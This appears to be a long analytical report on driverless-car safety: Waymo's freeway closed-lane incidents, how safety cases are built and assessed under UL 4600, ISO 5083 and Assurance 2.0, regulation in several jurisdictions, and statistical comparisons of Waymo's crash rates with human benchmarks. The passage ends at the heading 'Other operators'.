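In June, Koopman pointed out in *A Third Strike for Waymo on Failed Quick Fixes* that Waymo had also kept operating after quick fixes for school buses and flooded roads, and that further incidents followed. For floods, the interim remedy was to tighten the weather limits and update the maps, according to Waymo's recall papers at NHTSA. Koopman argues that such restrictions are hard to get right because a company can't track every hazard as it arises, and that Waymo should have taken the cars out of service after the first event on 11 April.

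That is easier to see in hindsight, but the argument is strong for freeways, where people may be working on foot in the closed lane and passengers can take another route. Koopman also asks whether a move to end-to-end machine learning has made repairs harder. The recall filings don't provide evidence either way.

The committee responded quickly in May, restricting freeway driving within a day. The decision to resume is harder to defend. The filings describe what the new software does but contain no test results, so outsiders can't judge how thoroughly Waymo checked it. If the October events were the first after the cars returned, the repair appeared to work for 14 weeks, but that means little without a count of the closed lanes the cars encountered and avoided.

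Cars running the same software will tend to make the same mistake at the same cones, so ten cars that pass one closure safely provide little more evidence than one. Seven cars entered closed lanes on one day in May, and five did on one day in April. To show with 95% confidence that its taxis enter fewer than one closure in 1,000, Waymo would need them to pass about 3,000 different closures without entering one. If a region has 20 new closures a night, that would take 150 nights. At that rate, the 37-day pause from 19 May to 25 June would have provided only 740 closures, enough to rule out failure rates above about one in 250.

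Most of the evidence therefore has to come from elsewhere. Engineers can start by reproducing every known event with the old software, to confirm that the test triggers the fault, and then run the new version. Next they can vary what the software may have relied on, such as the spacing of the cones, the signs, the lighting and the traffic in the open lanes, and stage some of these closures on a track. They also have to test whether the repair itself causes harm. A car that slows whenever it detects a possible construction zone will sometimes slow on an open freeway, where a lorry behind could hit it.

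California's restriction will remain until Waymo corrects the problems, according to KQED's *'Hazard to Public Safety'*. The state issues a separate permit for testing with a driver, so Waymo can presumably still test its cars near real closures with someone ready to steer away. It could then resume driverless freeway trips with a few cars in one region, and decide in advance to end the trial if any car enters a closed lane.

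## Writing the safety case and having it judged

A safety case brings together a company's reasons for approving a release, so that someone who took no part in the decision can check it. Those reasons are otherwise scattered across hazard tables, track results, simulations and committee minutes.

### Claims, arguments and evidence

A safety case is an argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe for one particular use and environment. UL 4600, a US safety standard for autonomous products, requires that argument to be compelling, comprehensible and valid. The claims are statements that could be false, such as "the taxi brakes in time". The evidence is test results, analyses and records. The argument is the reasoning by which the evidence supports a claim, or by which several small claims together support a larger one.

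For the example taxi, suppose a pedestrian steps out from behind a parked vehicle, close enough to require hard braking, once every 100,000 miles. The developer allows one injury of this kind per 30 million miles, so the taxi may injure the pedestrian in at most one of these encounters in 300. With invented test results, this part of the safety case might look like this:

| Part | Claim | Evidence |
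|---|---|---|
| Top claim | On the city's mapped streets, this software release is acceptably safe around pedestrians hidden by parked vehicles | The four claims below |
| Speed | The taxi passes at 20 mph or less wherever someone could step out 12 metres ahead | Recorded speeds from 5,000 passes on the street |
| Detection | The brakes take hold within half a second of a person coming into view | 300 track runs with dummies, none of them late |
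| Braking | The taxi slows by at least 7 m/s² | 50 brake tests |
| Closer encounters | Injuries to people who appear less than 12 metres ahead stay within the limit | Weighted simulations |

The argument depends on the stopping distance. At 20 mph, with a delay of half a second and braking at 7 m/s², the taxi stops in about 10 metres. If the claims about speed, detection and braking are all true, it stops short of anyone who appears at least 12 metres ahead. The last claim covers people who appear closer than that.

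### Attacking the fragment

A sympathetic reader might sign this off. An assessor should look for defeaters, which are doubts that would make a claim or a step in the argument fail:

| Part | Doubt | Evidence that would answer it |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | The taxi may slow only for vehicles its software classes as parked | Passes beside double-parked vans, skips and hedges |
| Detection | Every dummy stood upright in good light | Runs with crouching and costumed dummies and a low sun |
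| Braking | The tests took place on a dry road | Brake tests on wet roads and with worn tyres |
| Closer encounters | Simulated children may run out less often than real ones | Counts from street cameras, including near schools |
| The step from the four claims to the top claim | The taxi could hurt a hidden pedestrian in some other way, such as by pulling away with a small child in front of the bonnet | A second team's hazard analysis, with a test for each addition |

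The doubt about wet roads defeats the argument as it stands. If the taxi can brake at only 5 m/s² in the wet, it needs 12.5 metres to stop from 20 mph, so if a child appears 12 metres ahead, the taxi hits the child at about 5 mph. The developer can restrict the claim to dry roads, which takes rain out of the operating domain, or make the taxi pass at 19 mph in the wet, which shortens the stopping distance to 11.5 metres.

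There is also too little evidence on detection. With 95% confidence, 300 runs without a late response rule out only failure rates above 1%. If every late response injured someone, a 1% failure rate would cause injuries at three times the limit. The developer needs about 900 runs without a late response, and their mix of people, light and weather has to resemble the mix on the street.

Doubts about individual claims also add up. If the developer is 95% sure of each of the four claims and 95% sure that together they establish the top claim, the five doubts of 5% could total 25%, leaving only 75% confidence in the top claim. To guarantee at least 95%, the developer would need to be 99% sure on each of the five points. A real case has hundreds of claims, and few developers could justify a percentage for every one.

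### What the standards require

*Developing Safety Case for Automated Driving following UL 4600 & ISO 5083* (Mudunuri, Almasri and Fan, 2026) compares the two main standards. UL 4600 is organised around the claims made in the safety case. It covers the vehicle, the infrastructure it relies on and the developer's processes, including the quality of its test tools and its safety culture. It lists many topics that the developer must address or justify leaving out, but it sets no pass mark for driving. ISO/TS 5083 is organised around the engineering work. It covers design, verification and validation, with risk criteria, tests at several levels and monitoring after deployment. Under this standard, the safety case is the proof that a particular feature is acceptably safe in a particular environment.

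A developer can use ISO/TS 5083 to guide the work and UL 4600 to find gaps in the argument. The example developer could not determine from either standard whether one injury in 300 encounters is acceptable.

Assurance 2.0, which the computer scientists Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby developed, is a stricter way of writing the argument. Chen, Elizebeth and colleagues (2025), in *A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles*, explain that it makes defeaters part of the case itself, so the authors have to answer each one or openly accept it as residual risk. It also limits the argument to five kinds of step:

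| Step | What it does | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Concretion | Makes a vague claim specific | "Acceptably safe" becomes at most one injury in 300 encounters |
| Substitution | Replaces a claim with an equivalent or more useful one | A claim about children becomes a claim about dummies |
| Decomposition | Splits a claim into smaller ones | The top claim becomes four claims |
| Calculation | Derives a claim from numbers | Speed, delay and braking give a stop in 10 metres |
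| Evidence incorporation | Connects a claim to data | The track runs support the claim about dummies |

Where a step needs justifying, the authors add a side claim. For instance, the switch from children to dummies depends on the side claim that dummies are no easier to detect than children. In an ordinary safety case, that assumption might never be written down.

Bloomfield and Rushby want a safety case examined so thoroughly that no credible new information would overturn it. That seems unachievable for a taxi whose software changes every few weeks, but searching for defeaters is useful even if the search never ends. Chen and colleagues, at the University of Warwick and the driverless car developer Wayve, list other limits, including that confidence is hard to measure and such cases are hard to write by hand.

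One proposed template divides the work into requirements, testing and the period after deployment, then examines each stage under six headings borrowed from factory quality control: people, machines, methods, materials, measurement and environment. Its developers tried it on an end-to-end driving system. The template gives safety case writers more places to look for missing claims, but completing every heading does not ensure that the evidence is good.

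### How assessors grade a case

According to Wagner (2026), in *Agile Safety Case Assessments for Autonomous Vehicle Fleets*, more effort has gone into writing safety cases than into methods for judging them. Wagner presents a three-stage method, published by SAE in April 2026. Reviewers trace a safety case's argument to a case that other experts have already examined, such as the Open Autonomy Safety Case, and use a structured process to evaluate the quality of the evidence. Wagner applied the method to safety cases from several developers while the developers were still building their systems, so that they could fix gaps early.

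An assessor of the example taxi might grade the evidence like this:

| Evidence | Strength | Weakness | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded speeds from 5,000 passes | Real streets and the current release | Mostly quiet hours, few double-parked vehicles | Medium |
| 300 track runs | Real sensors and brakes | Too few, and all in good light | Weak for this claim |
| 50 brake tests | Direct measurement | Dry road only | Strong if the claim excludes rain |
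| Weighted simulations | Many close encounters | The development team chose how often children appear | Weak until someone checks the frequencies |

The grade given to a piece of evidence depends on the claim it is meant to support. The track runs would be strong evidence that the taxi usually detects an upright dummy, but that is not the claim the developer needs to support.

Comparing each new case with a reviewed one saves time and exposes missing topics. However, if the reviewed case omits a hazard, every assessor who relies on it may miss that hazard too. Developers and regulators could test assessors by giving them a safety case with deliberate flaws, such as test results from an old software release, and counting how many flaws they find.

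### What Aurora and Waymo have published

Aurora, which develops driverless trucks, published its safety case framework in 2021. The top claim is that Aurora's vehicles are acceptably safe to operate on public roads. Five others support this claim: the vehicles drive proficiently, remain safe when something fails, keep improving, and withstand misuse and unavoidable events, and the company is trustworthy. The last claim extends the case to management and safety culture, which test results do not cover.

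According to Axios' *How safe is safe enough?*, Aurora said it would not start driverless runs between Dallas and Houston until its safety case was fully closed, and reported that the case was 99% complete at the end of January 2025. This is a better rule than launching on a fixed date, but the percentage only measures progress on the case, which doesn't show how safe the trucks are. A case with 500 items would be 99% complete with five still open, and one of those five could be whether the truck detects a pedestrian at night. The public framework lists the claims but omits the test results and thresholds an outsider would need to check them.

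In Waymo's 2023 account of its method, Favarò and colleagues sort hazards into those from the system's architecture, those from its driving behaviour, and those that arise while the service is running. The safety case covers the whole ride-hailing service, including dispatch, remote assistance and roadside help, so it includes mistakes by remote workers. Waymo writes its claims in tables. It checks the credibility of the argument from the top down and of the evidence from the bottom up, and it also checks whether staff have put the methods into practice.

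Favarò and colleagues call their paper "a methods paper, not a results paper". Waymo has since published its twelve acceptance criteria, again without the numerical targets. An outsider can learn from both companies' publications which questions the developers considered, and can suggest missing ones, but cannot tell whether the answers justify a launch.

### Arguing for a conclusion already reached

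The people who write a safety case usually work for a company that wants to launch, and their task is to show that the system is safe. This encourages them to collect favourable evidence and stop looking once they have enough. Nancy Leveson, the engineer behind STPA, has criticised safety cases for this reason. Favarò and colleagues acknowledge the problem and hope that publishing their method will reduce it. Publishing the method makes it harder to change the rules after a bad result, but it doesn't disclose the results themselves.

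Writing the safety case late makes the bias worse. Chen and colleagues note that teams have traditionally written it near the end of development and sometimes use it to document decisions already made. By then, a serious doubt could delay the launch by months. A team that writes the claim about wet roads before designing the taxi can still choose a lower speed or better tyres.

In September 2006, a Nimrod, a British military aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan and all 14 people on board died. The aircraft had a recently completed safety case, and the project had an outside company as its independent adviser. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review of 2009 found that the case had missed the danger that caused the fire, and that the people responsible had assumed the aircraft was safe anyway because the type had flown for over 30 years.

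Developers can have people who don't report to the engineers write the safety case, or have a separate team look for flaws in it. An internal team like Waymo's knows the system well but works for the same company as the people it challenges, so it also helps if the team can take disagreements directly to the board.

Outside assessors have less to gain from a launch, although the developer often chooses and pays them. The trucking company Gatik hired an auditor to validate parts of its safety case, Axios reports. Waymo (2025) announced that the testing company TÜV SÜD had audited its safety case programme and its remote assistance. For the safety case, the auditors reviewed Waymo's policies for creating claims and finding evidence, and interviewed staff to check that they followed these policies. The auditors found that the programme met an industry consortium's guidance and the international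 standard ISO 15026-2. For remote assistance, they also spent several days on site.

These audits are useful evidence that Waymo follows its own procedures, but a company can follow a sound procedure and still reach a wrong conclusion. Waymo's remote worker gave the wrong answer about the school bus in Austin two months after the announcement. Waymo (2024) reported that TÜV SÜD had also reviewed its programme for working with emergency crews. In July 2026, NHTSA's head, Jonathan Morrison, called on the whole industry to stop its cars from interfering with those crews, according to Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026). Later that month, a California congressman introduced a bill on the same problem (ABC7 San Francisco, *New federal bill introduced by Bay Area lawmaker targets robotaxis*, 2026). These cases show that a favourable audit of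 a programme is weak evidence about how the cars will behave. They don't show that the audits were worthless, because nobody knows how many errors they prevented.

UL 4600 adds a safeguard after launch. The developer attaches a safety performance indicator to a claim, with a threshold at which the claim no longer holds. For the example taxi, the claim might be that it exceeds 20 mph on at most one in 10,000 passes beside a parked vehicle. In a week with 200,000 passes, that allows about 20 passes over the speed limit in the claim. If the logs contain 60, the claim is very probably false, and the developer has to reopen the safety case even if nobody was hurt.

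Waymo's school bus problem is some evidence that this can work, since the company's own monitoring led its engineers to the cause. But an indicator based only on the car's data can miss events that the car fails to recognise.

The evidence for these safeguards consists of individual cases and expert judgement. A convincing study would give similar safety cases to teams with and without independent reviewers and compare how many serious flaws each group missed.

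### The UN regulations

Under the UN regulations, the manufacturer writes the case but does not have the last word. The UN's vehicle forum adopted two of them on 24 June 2026, the date given in Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). They share most of their technical content:

- **Safety management.** The manufacturer needs an audited management system that covers development, production and use.
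- **Safety case.** It must submit claims, arguments and evidence that the system is free from unreasonable risk, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems*.
- **Monitoring in service.** It must report critical and significant occurrences after deployment, and the vehicle must store safety-relevant data.

In March, the Japanese co-chair of the drafting group explained that the drafts relied more on these three elements than on strict pass-or-fail tests (GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026)). This approach suits self-driving vehicles because their designs differ widely and no fixed set of tests could cover every street. But it also makes the result depend heavily on the skill of the people who read the case.

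The two regulations belong to different treaties. One, now numbered UN Regulation 185, is for countries where an authority approves a vehicle type before sale, and other participating countries can recognise that approval. It cannot take effect before late January 2027. During drafting, Switzerland asked whether the requirements on an authority's competence also applied to authorities that only receive another country's approval, and the UK's representative replied that they applied only to the authority that grants it. Relying on the granting authority's review avoids repeating it in dozens of countries, but a weak review in one country could then affect the others.

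The other is a global technical regulation, which also suits countries that do not approve vehicles in advance, such as the US. Its adoption does not by itself change national law. According to NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026), each country is expected to start a process for adopting all or part of it, or to explain in writing why it cannot.

Carmakers welcomed the outcome, and their representative said it bridged the different systems of certification. The FIA, which represents motoring clubs, was more cautious and called the regulations the beginning of an evolving framework, not the "definitive validation of this technology" (FIA's *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* (2026)).

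### The EU, the UK and China

The EU already requires approval before sale. Under its 2022 regulation, the approval authority audits the manufacturer's safety management system, assesses the safety concept and has the vehicle tested. The regulation originally covered only small production runs. Member states still decide where driverless services may operate, so an EU-approved vehicle can lack permission to carry passengers in a given city.

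In Britain, the Automated Vehicles Act 2024 gives the decision to the government, which can authorise a vehicle if it drives itself safely and legally by the standard of careful and competent human drivers. A company has to take responsibility for how each authorised vehicle drives, and the Act makes it a crime to withhold or falsify safety information. That should discourage a developer from leaving an unfavourable test out of its case, although it does nothing about tests the developer never ran. The government has planned to have the full system in place in the second half of 2027.

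China combines national rules with local permits for driverless services. In January 2026, its representative told the UN group that its national regulation was based on the UN draft but had additional and more detailed provisions. More detailed rules give assessors firmer grounds for refusing a vehicle, but regulators may have to revise them more often as designs change.

### Self-certification in the US

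In the US, the federal government has traditionally regulated vehicles and the states have regulated drivers (Buckley, Wu and colleagues, 2026, *State of U.S. Automated Vehicle Policy*). A driverless taxi is both vehicle and driver, which leaves room for gaps. Manufacturers certify for themselves that a vehicle meets the federal standards, and NHTSA can investigate and order recalls afterwards. Those standards cover equipment such as brakes and mirrors, not how well software drives, so even full compliance shows little about whether a car will slow down beside a parked van. In September 2026, NHTSA was investigating whether Tesla's Cybercab complied with the standards, according to Bode (2026, *Musk's Robotaxis Under Investigation For Dodging Safety Standards*).

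NHTSA wants to add requirements for driving behaviour. Morrison said the agency would first seek comments on which "behavioral competencies" to test, and hoped to finish before President Trump's term ends. The aim is an objective standard that lets a manufacturer know for certain whether its vehicle passes. Such a standard would be easier to enforce than a safety case, but a developer could tune its software to a published test. A regulator could sensibly use both, with fixed tests as a minimum and a safety case for everything the tests leave out.

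Two bills in Congress would make safety cases compulsory:

| | SELF DRIVE Act | BUILD America 250 Act |
|---|---|---|
| Vehicles | Vehicles with automated driving systems | Driverless trucks and other commercial vehicles between states |
| What the case must show | No unreasonable risk of accidents, death or injury | At least as safe as a human-driven vehicle |
| Progress | 12–11 vote in a House panel, February 2026 | 62–2 vote in a House committee, May 2026 |

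The first bill, Bill Sponsor's *SELF DRIVE Act of 2026* (2026), would as introduced require a manufacturer to complete a safety case for each version of its system, but to give it to NHTSA only on request. The case would have to describe the hardware, software and operating domain, the hazard analyses, and the acceptance criteria and results. States could no longer ban the sale of a system whose manufacturer had developed such a case, even if no regulator had read it.

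Briceno (2026), in *Congress moves to set national rules for self-driving cars, overriding states*, reports the narrow vote. PolicySoup's *H.R. 7390 (119th) Passage Likelihood* still listed the bill as in committee in August. Peters, Fischer and Little (2026), in *House Passes Autonomous Vehicles Framework for Commercial Motor Vehicles*, report that the truck bill has had more bipartisan support. That bill would give the Department of Transportation two years to write the standard. This Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and any bill it has not passed by then lapses.

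California's own rules, finalised in April 2026, require a company applying for a permit to submit a comprehensive description of its safety case, which the DMV reviews, with outside experts if necessary (Sidley's *California Finalizes a New Regulatory Regime for Testing and Deploying Autonomous Vehicles* (2026)). Most companies also need 50,000 test miles with a driver and another 50,000 without one. Sidley notes that no other state sets a number of miles. The requirement is a very weak statistical test, since 50,000 miles without a collision rule out only collision rates above about one per 17,000 miles, but it does guarantee some experience on real streets.

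The state can also reopen its decision. Police can report a driverless car's traffic violations on a special form, which the company must pass on to the DMV within 72 hours, or 24 if the officer saw a danger. The DMV can then limit a company's fleet size, locations, speeds or weather conditions instead of withdrawing the whole permit, according to California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*. The DMV imposed this kind of targeted restriction in November 2026, when it banned Waymo from freeways.

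### Whether the manufacturer should be the judge

In 2021, Waymo proposed that federal regulation begin with manufacturers certifying their own detailed safety cases. A manufacturer knows its system better than anyone outside the company, and few regulators have enough specialists to review every release. Advance approval also takes time. In California, companies need a permit modification, with further safety case documents, for any of seven kinds of change, including new days of operation. Covington's *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026) warns companies to allow for the delay. Requiring such approval for every software update could delay safety repairs as well as new features.

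Companies also want one national standard. Don Burnette, who runs the driverless truck company Kodiak, argues in CCJ's *Bill establishing federal rules for driverless trucks* that a national standard should replace "today's patchwork of state regulations". The argument is strong for a truck that crosses several states in a day, but weaker for a city taxi. A national standard also doesn't have to rely on self-certification.

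Consumer Reports supports safety cases but warns that without meaningful independent evaluation they could become a "documentation exercise", in which the manufacturer alone decides whether its system is safe enough. It suggests that NHTSA evaluate the claims itself or require independent experts to do so. Michael Brooks of the Center for Auto Safety objects that the SELF DRIVE Act would not require companies to submit their safety cases routinely, according to Smart Cities Dive. In written testimony on the draft bill, Brooks (2026) said it would allow commercial deployment without "even minimal safety evaluation by federal authorities".

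The critics have the better argument about the first launch and major expansions. A manufacturer that misjudges its own system will certify it in good faith, and NHTSA may then ask for the case only after someone has been hurt. The industry's concern about delay is more persuasive for small updates, but the structure of the case could help limit the delay. An update that changes how the taxi recognises parked vehicles, for example, reopens the claim about speed but not the one about braking. An assessor could review the affected claims before release and sample the rest later.

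The reviewer would also need access to the raw results and the power to order new tests. In the example, a reviewer who read only the developer's summary would learn that none of the 300 track runs was late, but would need the test logs to discover that every dummy stood upright in good light.

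## Whether deployment reduces crashes

In a safety case, the developer commits to a prediction about harm on the road. Once the fleet is in service, outsiders can compare its crashes with those of human drivers if they know how far it has driven. *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), a summary from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, reports that Waymo is the only US operator that voluntarily discloses its driverless mileage. Nearly all the good evidence is therefore about Waymo.

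### Waymo's record to June 2026

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's taxis had driven 271.3 million rider-only miles in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. Waymo counts crashes on those miles whoever caused them, and compares the rates with a human benchmark for surface streets in the same areas:

| Outcome | Waymo, per million miles | Human benchmark | Difference |
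|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% fewer |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% fewer |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% fewer |

The taxis had about 182 injury crashes, and human drivers would have had about 1,023 over the same distance. The Santa Monica collision, which left the child with minor injuries, should be one of the 182.

The last row comes from about 3 crashes against an expected 58. With so few events, luck could have moved the result a good deal, and an exact Poisson interval shows how far. Its lower limit a is the average at which three or more crashes would occur only 2.5% of the time. Its upper limit b is the average at which three or fewer would occur only 2.5% of the time:

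1 − e^(−a) (1 + a + a²/2) = 0.025, so a = 0.62

e^(−b) (1 + b + b²/2 + b³/6) = 0.025, so b = 8.77

Dividing both by 58 gives a true rate for Waymo of between 1% and 15% of the human rate, a reduction of 85% to 99%, which is too large to be due to chance alone.

Counting errors are a bigger worry. Waymo counts a crash in this category only if a police report confirms a serious injury, and marks the case as unknown if it doesn't have the report. Two more confirmed cases would cut the reduction to 91%. A single crash involving two Waymos can also count twice, because the rate is based on crashed vehicles. On 16 November 2026, a car travelling at speed hit a stopped Waymo in Phoenix and pushed it into a second one, leaving one person with life-threatening injuries (The Machine Record's *A four-vehicle crash involving two Waymo robotaxis stopped at an intersection*). That crash could add two to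 the total of three.

The figures for single cities are much weaker evidence. Waymo lists a 100% reduction in serious crashes for Atlanta, but human drivers would have been expected to have only about 1.9 such crashes there. A fleet no safer than human drivers would have a 15% chance of having none.

### Deaths

Waymo doesn't report deaths separately because it has not yet driven far enough for a statistically significant result, but a rough comparison is possible. Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), in *Rise of the machines*, counted 4,895 human drivers in fatal crashes over about 222 billion miles, in the urban areas and years in which Waymo operated. At that rate, human drivers would have been in about six fatal crashes over 271.3 million miles.

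Reyes Law, a Texas law firm, counts three fatal crashes involving Waymo vehicles through August 2026:

- In January 2025, a Tesla travelling at about 95 mph hit vehicles waiting at a red light in San Francisco, including an empty Waymo, according to Humanoid Liability, a site that tracks such incidents. NBC Bay Area called it the first fatal crash involving a driverless car.
- In September 2025, a motorcyclist in Tempe ran into the back of an empty Waymo that was yielding to a pedestrian. Less than a second later another vehicle hit the rider and drove off (Boing Boing (2025), quoting local news and Waymo).
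- In August 2026, a driver in Dallas hit a man crossing the street, and the impact pushed him into a Waymo coming the other way (FOX 4's *Pedestrian struck by 2 vehicles, including Waymo*).

Two of these fatal crashes happened before the end of June. The exact interval for two events runs from 0.24 to 7.22, so the true rate could be anywhere between 4% and 120% of the human one. A fleet with the same fatal crash rate as human drivers would have a 6% chance of two or fewer fatal crashes. The six fatal crashes expected at the human rate may also be too high for Waymo's streets, because about a fifth of the human drivers' crashes in the data happened on roads with limits above 45 mph, and none of Waymo's did.

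In all three cases the Waymo seems to have been caught up in someone else's collision. The cases still belong in the count, because the human figures also include drivers who did nothing wrong. The fleet has now driven nearly 275 million miles, the distance required for a test with no deaths. With two deaths, it would need about 327 million miles before the interval excluded the human rate. If the Dallas death is counted as a third, the fleet would need about 397 million.

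### Which crashes the taxis avoid

Waymo also sorts its injury crashes by type. The largest groups are:

| Type of crash | Expected at human rates | Waymo | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicles meeting at junctions | 404 | 15 | −96% |
| Front-to-rear | 169 | 88 | −48% |
| Pedestrian | 93 | 7 | −93% |
| Single vehicle | 72 | 2 | −97% |
| Side to side | 68 | 12 | −82% |
| Cyclist | 65 | 9 | −86% |
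| Secondary crash | 55 | 23 | −59% |
| Motorcycle | 43 | 8 | −82% |

The gain is smallest for front-to-rear collisions, which make up almost half of Waymo's injury crashes. Every two-vehicle collision of this kind has one car that hits and one that is hit. A taxi that never hit the car ahead, but was hit from behind as often as the average car, would therefore be in half as many of these collisions as the average driver. Waymo's figure of 48% is close to that.

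Other data support this explanation. Teoh and colleagues found that Waymo's cars ran into the vehicle ahead 91% less often than human drivers did, and that other drivers ran into Waymo's cars 40% less often. The second figure comes from 13 crashes and could be anything from 65% less often to 3% more. In *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, Jang (2026) examined rear-end crashes above a severity threshold across all operators. For every 100 in which another vehicle hit the driverless car, there were about 12 in which the driverless car hit another vehicle. If driverless cars get hit more often because they brake abruptly, this ratio makes them look better than they are.

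The near absence of single-vehicle crashes also appears in earlier data. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (2020), which covered 6.1 million miles around Phoenix, reported no road departures or collisions with fixed objects. Kusano (2025), in *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks*, found no type of crash in which Waymo was significantly worse than human drivers over 56.7 million miles. Some types are still too rare to judge. In the current data, airbags deployed in nine head-on crashes, compared with an expected 13, and the difference could easily be due to chance.

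### How the benchmark is built

Waymo's count of injury crashes is fairly reliable, since the law requires it to report them. The figure for human drivers, 3.77, depends on many more decisions. Waymo starts with police reports and official mileage estimates for the counties it serves, then counts only passenger vehicles on the kinds of road its taxis use.

It then counts crashed vehicles rather than crashes. If two human drivers each cover 100 miles and then collide, there has been one crash in 200 miles, but each driver has crashed after 100. A self-driving taxi that collides with a vehicle outside its fleet after 100 miles has the same record as each of them. Dividing the number of crashes by total mileage would make the taxi's crash rate look twice as high as theirs.

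Many people never report their crashes, and NHTSA estimates that police records omit 32% of injury crashes. Waymo therefore divides the recorded rate for human drivers by 0.68, though the estimate is national and the true share may vary by city. Waymo makes no correction for crashes that deploy airbags or cause serious injuries, which probably tilts those comparisons slightly in favour of human drivers.

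In March 2025, Waymo began weighting the human crash rates it uses as benchmarks by where its taxis drive in each city, according to its release notes (Waymo, 2025). Dense districts have more crashes per mile, and the taxis spend more time there. Waymo's benchmark for San Francisco is 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, while Teoh and colleagues found 1.27 for the whole urbanised area. Correcting the 1.27 for unreported crashes raises it only to 1.87, and most of the remaining gap probably comes from the different areas covered. Waymo's San Francisco rate of 0.67 is 90% lower than its own benchmark, but would be 64% lower than the corrected figure of 1.87. Weighting by district is fairer in principle, but the San Francisco result depends heavily on doing it correctly.

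Freeways have fewer crashes per mile than city streets, so including them would lower the benchmark crash rate. Waymo leaves freeways out because most of its miles were on surface streets. The comparison therefore doesn't show that Waymo is safe on freeways, where it has had to suspend service because of closed lanes.

Driverless taxis also have no one inside to hurt when they are on their way to a pickup, whereas a human-driven car always has at least one person in it. In Jang's sample of 167 driverless crashes, someone was injured in 14% of those with an empty car and 44% of those with passengers, or 28% overall. Someone was injured in 66% of the crashes with human drivers. Jang calculates that empty cars account for about 42% of the difference between 28% and 66%. Their effect on the injury crash rate is smaller. If every Waymo had carried passengers, and injuries had risen in the same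 proportion as in Jang's sample, Waymo's rate would be about 1.04 per million miles. Airbags deploy whether or not anyone is on board, and crashes in which they deploy are also down, by 82%.

The table shows how some of these choices affect the main result. The freeway row is based on the assumption that freeways carry 40% of human miles and on Teoh and colleagues' finding that 22% of crashes happened there.

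| Change to the method | Waymo | Human | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% |
| No correction for unreported crashes | 0.67 | 2.56 | 74% |
| Freeways included in the human data | 0.67 | 2.90 | 77% |
| Every taxi occupied | 1.04 | 3.77 | 72% |
| No correction, and every taxi occupied | 1.04 | 2.56 | 59% |

Even the least favorable row shows a large reduction. It seems safe to conclude that Waymo's taxis are in far fewer injury crashes per mile than the average driver on similar streets, but the 82% figure is only an estimate.

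### Insurance claims and newer cars

The average car on the road is older than a Waymo and often lacks automatic braking, so some of the advantage could come from the vehicle. Police data make this hard to separate, but insurance data don't. The reinsurer Swiss Re, working with Waymo, compared liability claims over 25.3 million miles. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) summarises the results:

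| Compared with | Property damage claims | Bodily injury claims |
|---|---|---|
| All human-driven vehicles | 88% fewer | 92% fewer |
| Latest-generation vehicles | 86% fewer | 90% fewer |

Newer cars evidently explain only a little of the difference. Claims data are also unaffected by which crashes people report to the police. But a liability claim depends on who was to blame, so there is usually no claim against Waymo when someone hits its taxi from behind. These figures are therefore closer to a measure of how often Waymo causes harm than of how often it is in a crash. The study is also only partly independent, because Waymo took part in it.

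### Where the 68% figure comes from

In July 2026, news outlets such as Electrek reported that Waymo's cars have 68% fewer crashes than human drivers. The figure comes from a preprint by Teoh and colleagues at IIHS, who don't work for Waymo but had to use its mileage data.

The researchers began with 1,692 federal crash records from 2021 to 2024 and removed duplicates and events that were not real crashes on public roads, which left 736. They then read each description and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported the incident to the police. They decided that 159 would or might have been reported. Of these, 64 involved Waymo's driverless cars, which had driven 50 million miles. This is a rate of 1.28 per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers.

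Everything depends on that judgement. Waymo's driverless cars had 372 incidents in the final sample:

| Incidents counted | Per million miles | Compared with human drivers |
|---|---|---|
| All 372 | 7.4 | 83% more |
| The 64 rated yes or maybe | 1.28 | 68% fewer |
| The 25 rated yes | 0.50 | 88% fewer |

The first row is unfair to Waymo, because it had to report scrapes that no human driver would report. As a check, the researchers looked at how often the records mentioned police involvement, and found it in 68% of incidents rated "yes", 42% of those rated "maybe" and 16% of those rated "no". They take this as a sign that their method is conservative. But the "no" group is so large that 16% of it is still many incidents. Applying the three shares to Waymo's 372 incidents gives about 83 with police involvement, and a reduction of 59%. Police may, however, be more likely to attend when the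 car has no driver.

The results also varied by city. Waymo's crash rate was 76% lower than the human benchmark in Phoenix, 71% lower in Los Angeles and 35% lower in San Francisco, but 3% higher in Austin, where it had driven very little. Its injury crash rate was 81% lower overall, almost the same as Waymo's own figure, although the two teams built their human benchmarks quite differently.

### What a comparison without mileage means

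Abdel-Aty and Ding's matched comparison in Nature Communications seems to show that automated cars are about five times as likely as human-driven cars to crash at dawn or dusk (odds ratio 5.25). The odds ratio was also above 1 for turning (1.98), but below 1 for rain (0.34) and rear-end crashes (0.46).

The study had no mileage data, so its odds ratios compare the mix of crashes, not the risk per mile. Suppose a fleet has one crash per million miles and human drivers have four, and that 10% of the fleet's crashes and 5% of the human drivers' crashes happen at dusk. The fleet has half as many dusk crashes per mile, yet its odds ratio for dusk is 2.1. The study's ratio of 5.25 for dawn and dusk also appears only after matching. In the full data, which include vehicles with driver assistance, dawn and dusk account for 3.5% of the automated vehicles' crashes and 4.9% of the human drivers'. The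 finding is a good reason to test perception in low light, but it can't show that driverless taxis are dangerous at dusk.

Jang found the opposite for turning. Crashes in which one vehicle turns across another's path were less than half as common among driverless crashes as among human ones. Jang considers the two studies too different to compare directly. A language model sorted the crashes in Jang's study by type, and its labels matched the federal codes in only 74% of the cases that could be checked, although further checks suggest that such errors can't easily explain the result.

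### Other operators

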